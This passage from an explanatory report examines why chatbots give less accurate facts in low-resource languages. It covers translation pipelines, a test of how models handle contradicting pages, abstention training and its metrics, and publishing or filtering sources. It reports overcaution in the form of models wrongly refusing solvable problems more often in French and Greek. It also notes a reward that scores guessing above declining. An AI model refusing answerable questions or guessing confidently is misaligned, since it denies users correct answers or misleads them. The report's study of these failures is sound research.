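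Their software missed more passages in small languages, which exaggerates the difference. If their estimated error rates apply here, the true shares are roughly 95% and 56%. A Wikipedia page in a small language would still lack nearly half the facts, and many subjects have no page at all. Only 61% of the facts in FactNet concern a subject with a page in two or more languages.

For these facts, a chatbot has to use a page in another language. In Ki and colleagues' experiment, the large commercial models did this well when nothing contradicted the page. Getting the page to the model is harder, which is why many developers translate.

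### Translating the question or the pages

A developer can translate the question before searching, translate the pages afterwards, or both. Amiraz and colleagues summarise earlier tests, which had conflicting results. One group got good results by translating the question and the documents into English and then translating the answer back. Another found that this fails with weaker translation software, and a third found that searching directly across languages worked better than translating first.

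Newer tests also suggest that translation quality matters. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches social media posts with the English-language scientific papers they mention. Translating the posts with a small model improved the results for French but slightly worsened them for German. The system in *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) searched for existing fact-checks of a claim, a task that is useful against propaganda. Translated text worked better than the original or a combination of the two when the claim and the fact-check were in different languages, but the combination improved the results when they were in the same language.

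Many users would not notice such translation. If a chatbot translates every question into English and the answer back, a Bengali speaker and an English speaker will tend to get the same answer. That removes the visible difference between languages, but it doesn't make the answer true. Ki and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.5 gave the original fact when an English page contradicted a page in the source language, such as Japanese or Bengali:

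| Which page was false | Asked in the source language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| The English page | 84.9% | 16.8% |
| The source-language page | 20.4% | 76.5% |

The first row comes from a smaller sample in which the model also received four pages from a web search, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. But they show that translating the question into English would protect a Bengali speaker from a false Bengali page and expose them to a false English one. If both kinds of false page were equally common, the average would be about the same, at 53% in the source language and 47% in English.

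Translating the pages as well would remove the cue the model seems to follow but leave it with two contradictory texts in English. A chatbot could tell the user that the sources disagree. If it picks one without mentioning the conflict, users in every language may get the same false answer, and comparing answers across languages will no longer reveal the problem. Users who can't read English will also have trouble checking the pages behind the answer.

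### Teaching models to decline

When neither training nor search supplies a fact, the safest answer is usually "I don't know", but models rarely give it. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a version of Qwen 2.5 about 2,000 facts, and both declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 22% of the questions falsely in English, 36% in a middle group of languages and 44% in the group with the least text. This suggests that models make up more answers in languages with less text, but the facts may also have been harder there, because the researchers used a different part of their sample for each language group.

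Developers can train a model to decline to answer by rewriting the example answers to questions it gets wrong. According to the overview in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), models trained this way have trouble applying the habit to new subjects, and later training for other purposes can weaken it. Some consistency training might also weaken it. The reward in *PolyFact*, for example, subtracts half a point for any answer that isn't one of the options, so "I don't know" would score worse than a wrong guess. The researchers didn't report whether the trained models declined less often.

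*CausalAbstain* (2025), which proposes a method for several languages, uses a common measure of success:

abstention accuracy = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) ÷ all questions

This measure can hide a large difference between well-covered and poorly covered subjects. Suppose that a model withholds 80% of its wrong answers but also 20% of its right ones:

| | Well-covered subject | Poorly covered subject |
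|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100, before declining | 80 | 30 |
| Right answers the user still gets | 64 | 24 |
| Wrong answers the user still gets | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 6% | 37% |
| Abstention accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The model declines equally well in both columns, but its answers about the poorly covered subject are six times as likely to be wrong. A model that declined every question about that subject would still score 70%. To protect users equally, a developer would have to make the model decline more readily on poorly covered subjects, and it would then withhold more correct answers from users who ask about them.

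How often models wrongly refuse answerable questions may also depend on the language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. All the models declined more often when warned that a problem might have no solution. The multilingual models spotted unsolvable problems about equally well in all three languages, but wrongly declined more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. In two models adapted to a particular language, correct and wrong refusals both rose in that language. An unsolvable problem differs from an unknown fact, so these results are only weak evidence of what would happen with questions about banks or elections.

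Abstention should help most against invented web addresses. Cheang and colleagues could usually detect when a model was about to invent something about a completely unfamiliar subject, and a customer who gets no address won't be sent to a fraudster's copy of the login page. Abstention helps much less against planted pages. A chatbot that has just retrieved a page naming the wrong polling station has an answer and a source, so a rule to decline when it lacks information wouldn't apply. And a user who gets no answer may then search the same data void.

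### Publishing more and filtering sources

Officials and companies can close a source gap, which training and search can't do, by publishing the missing information themselves. An election office could publish election dates and polling places in the languages its voters speak, and a bank could do the same with its login address and phone number. This takes a few pages of text, far less than training a model does. Giving each name in both scripts might also help models match names across languages.

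Ki and colleagues' results suggest that this would work when the pages agree, because the language of the question hardly mattered for most models in that case. Nobody has tested how well an official page in Bengali would compete with false Bengali pages. The Swiggy case is discouraging, because Google's AI Mode gave customers phone numbers for a helpline even though Swiggy had stated on its own site that no such helpline existed.

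Officials also have to keep every version up to date. In the audit of US voting rules, several chatbots gave old deadlines in both English and Spanish. If an office corrects its English page but not the Bengali one, a chatbot that prioritizes pages in the user's language may use the outdated version. An unmaintained translation could then do more harm than having no translation, even if nobody is spreading propaganda.

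The other approach is to remove unreliable sites from search results and training data. Blocking sites in search takes effect immediately and could stop a chatbot from citing known Pravda sites. But a network can buy new addresses, and false statements can also arrive through Wikipedia, as they did in Re:Baltica's experiment. In training data, blocking by site would miss most of the state-coordinated Chinese-language text that Waight and colleagues found.

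Filtering also removes a larger share of the text in languages that have little to begin with. According to figures collected by Li and colleagues, removing government-controlled outlets would eliminate less than 0.2% of English pages, almost 6% of Khmer pages and about 10% of Uyghur pages. The effect also depends on which outlets are listed. The list behind those figures counts Radio Free Asia's parent agency as government-controlled, so a developer who used it could remove the broadcaster's Uyghur reporting along with the Chinese government's.
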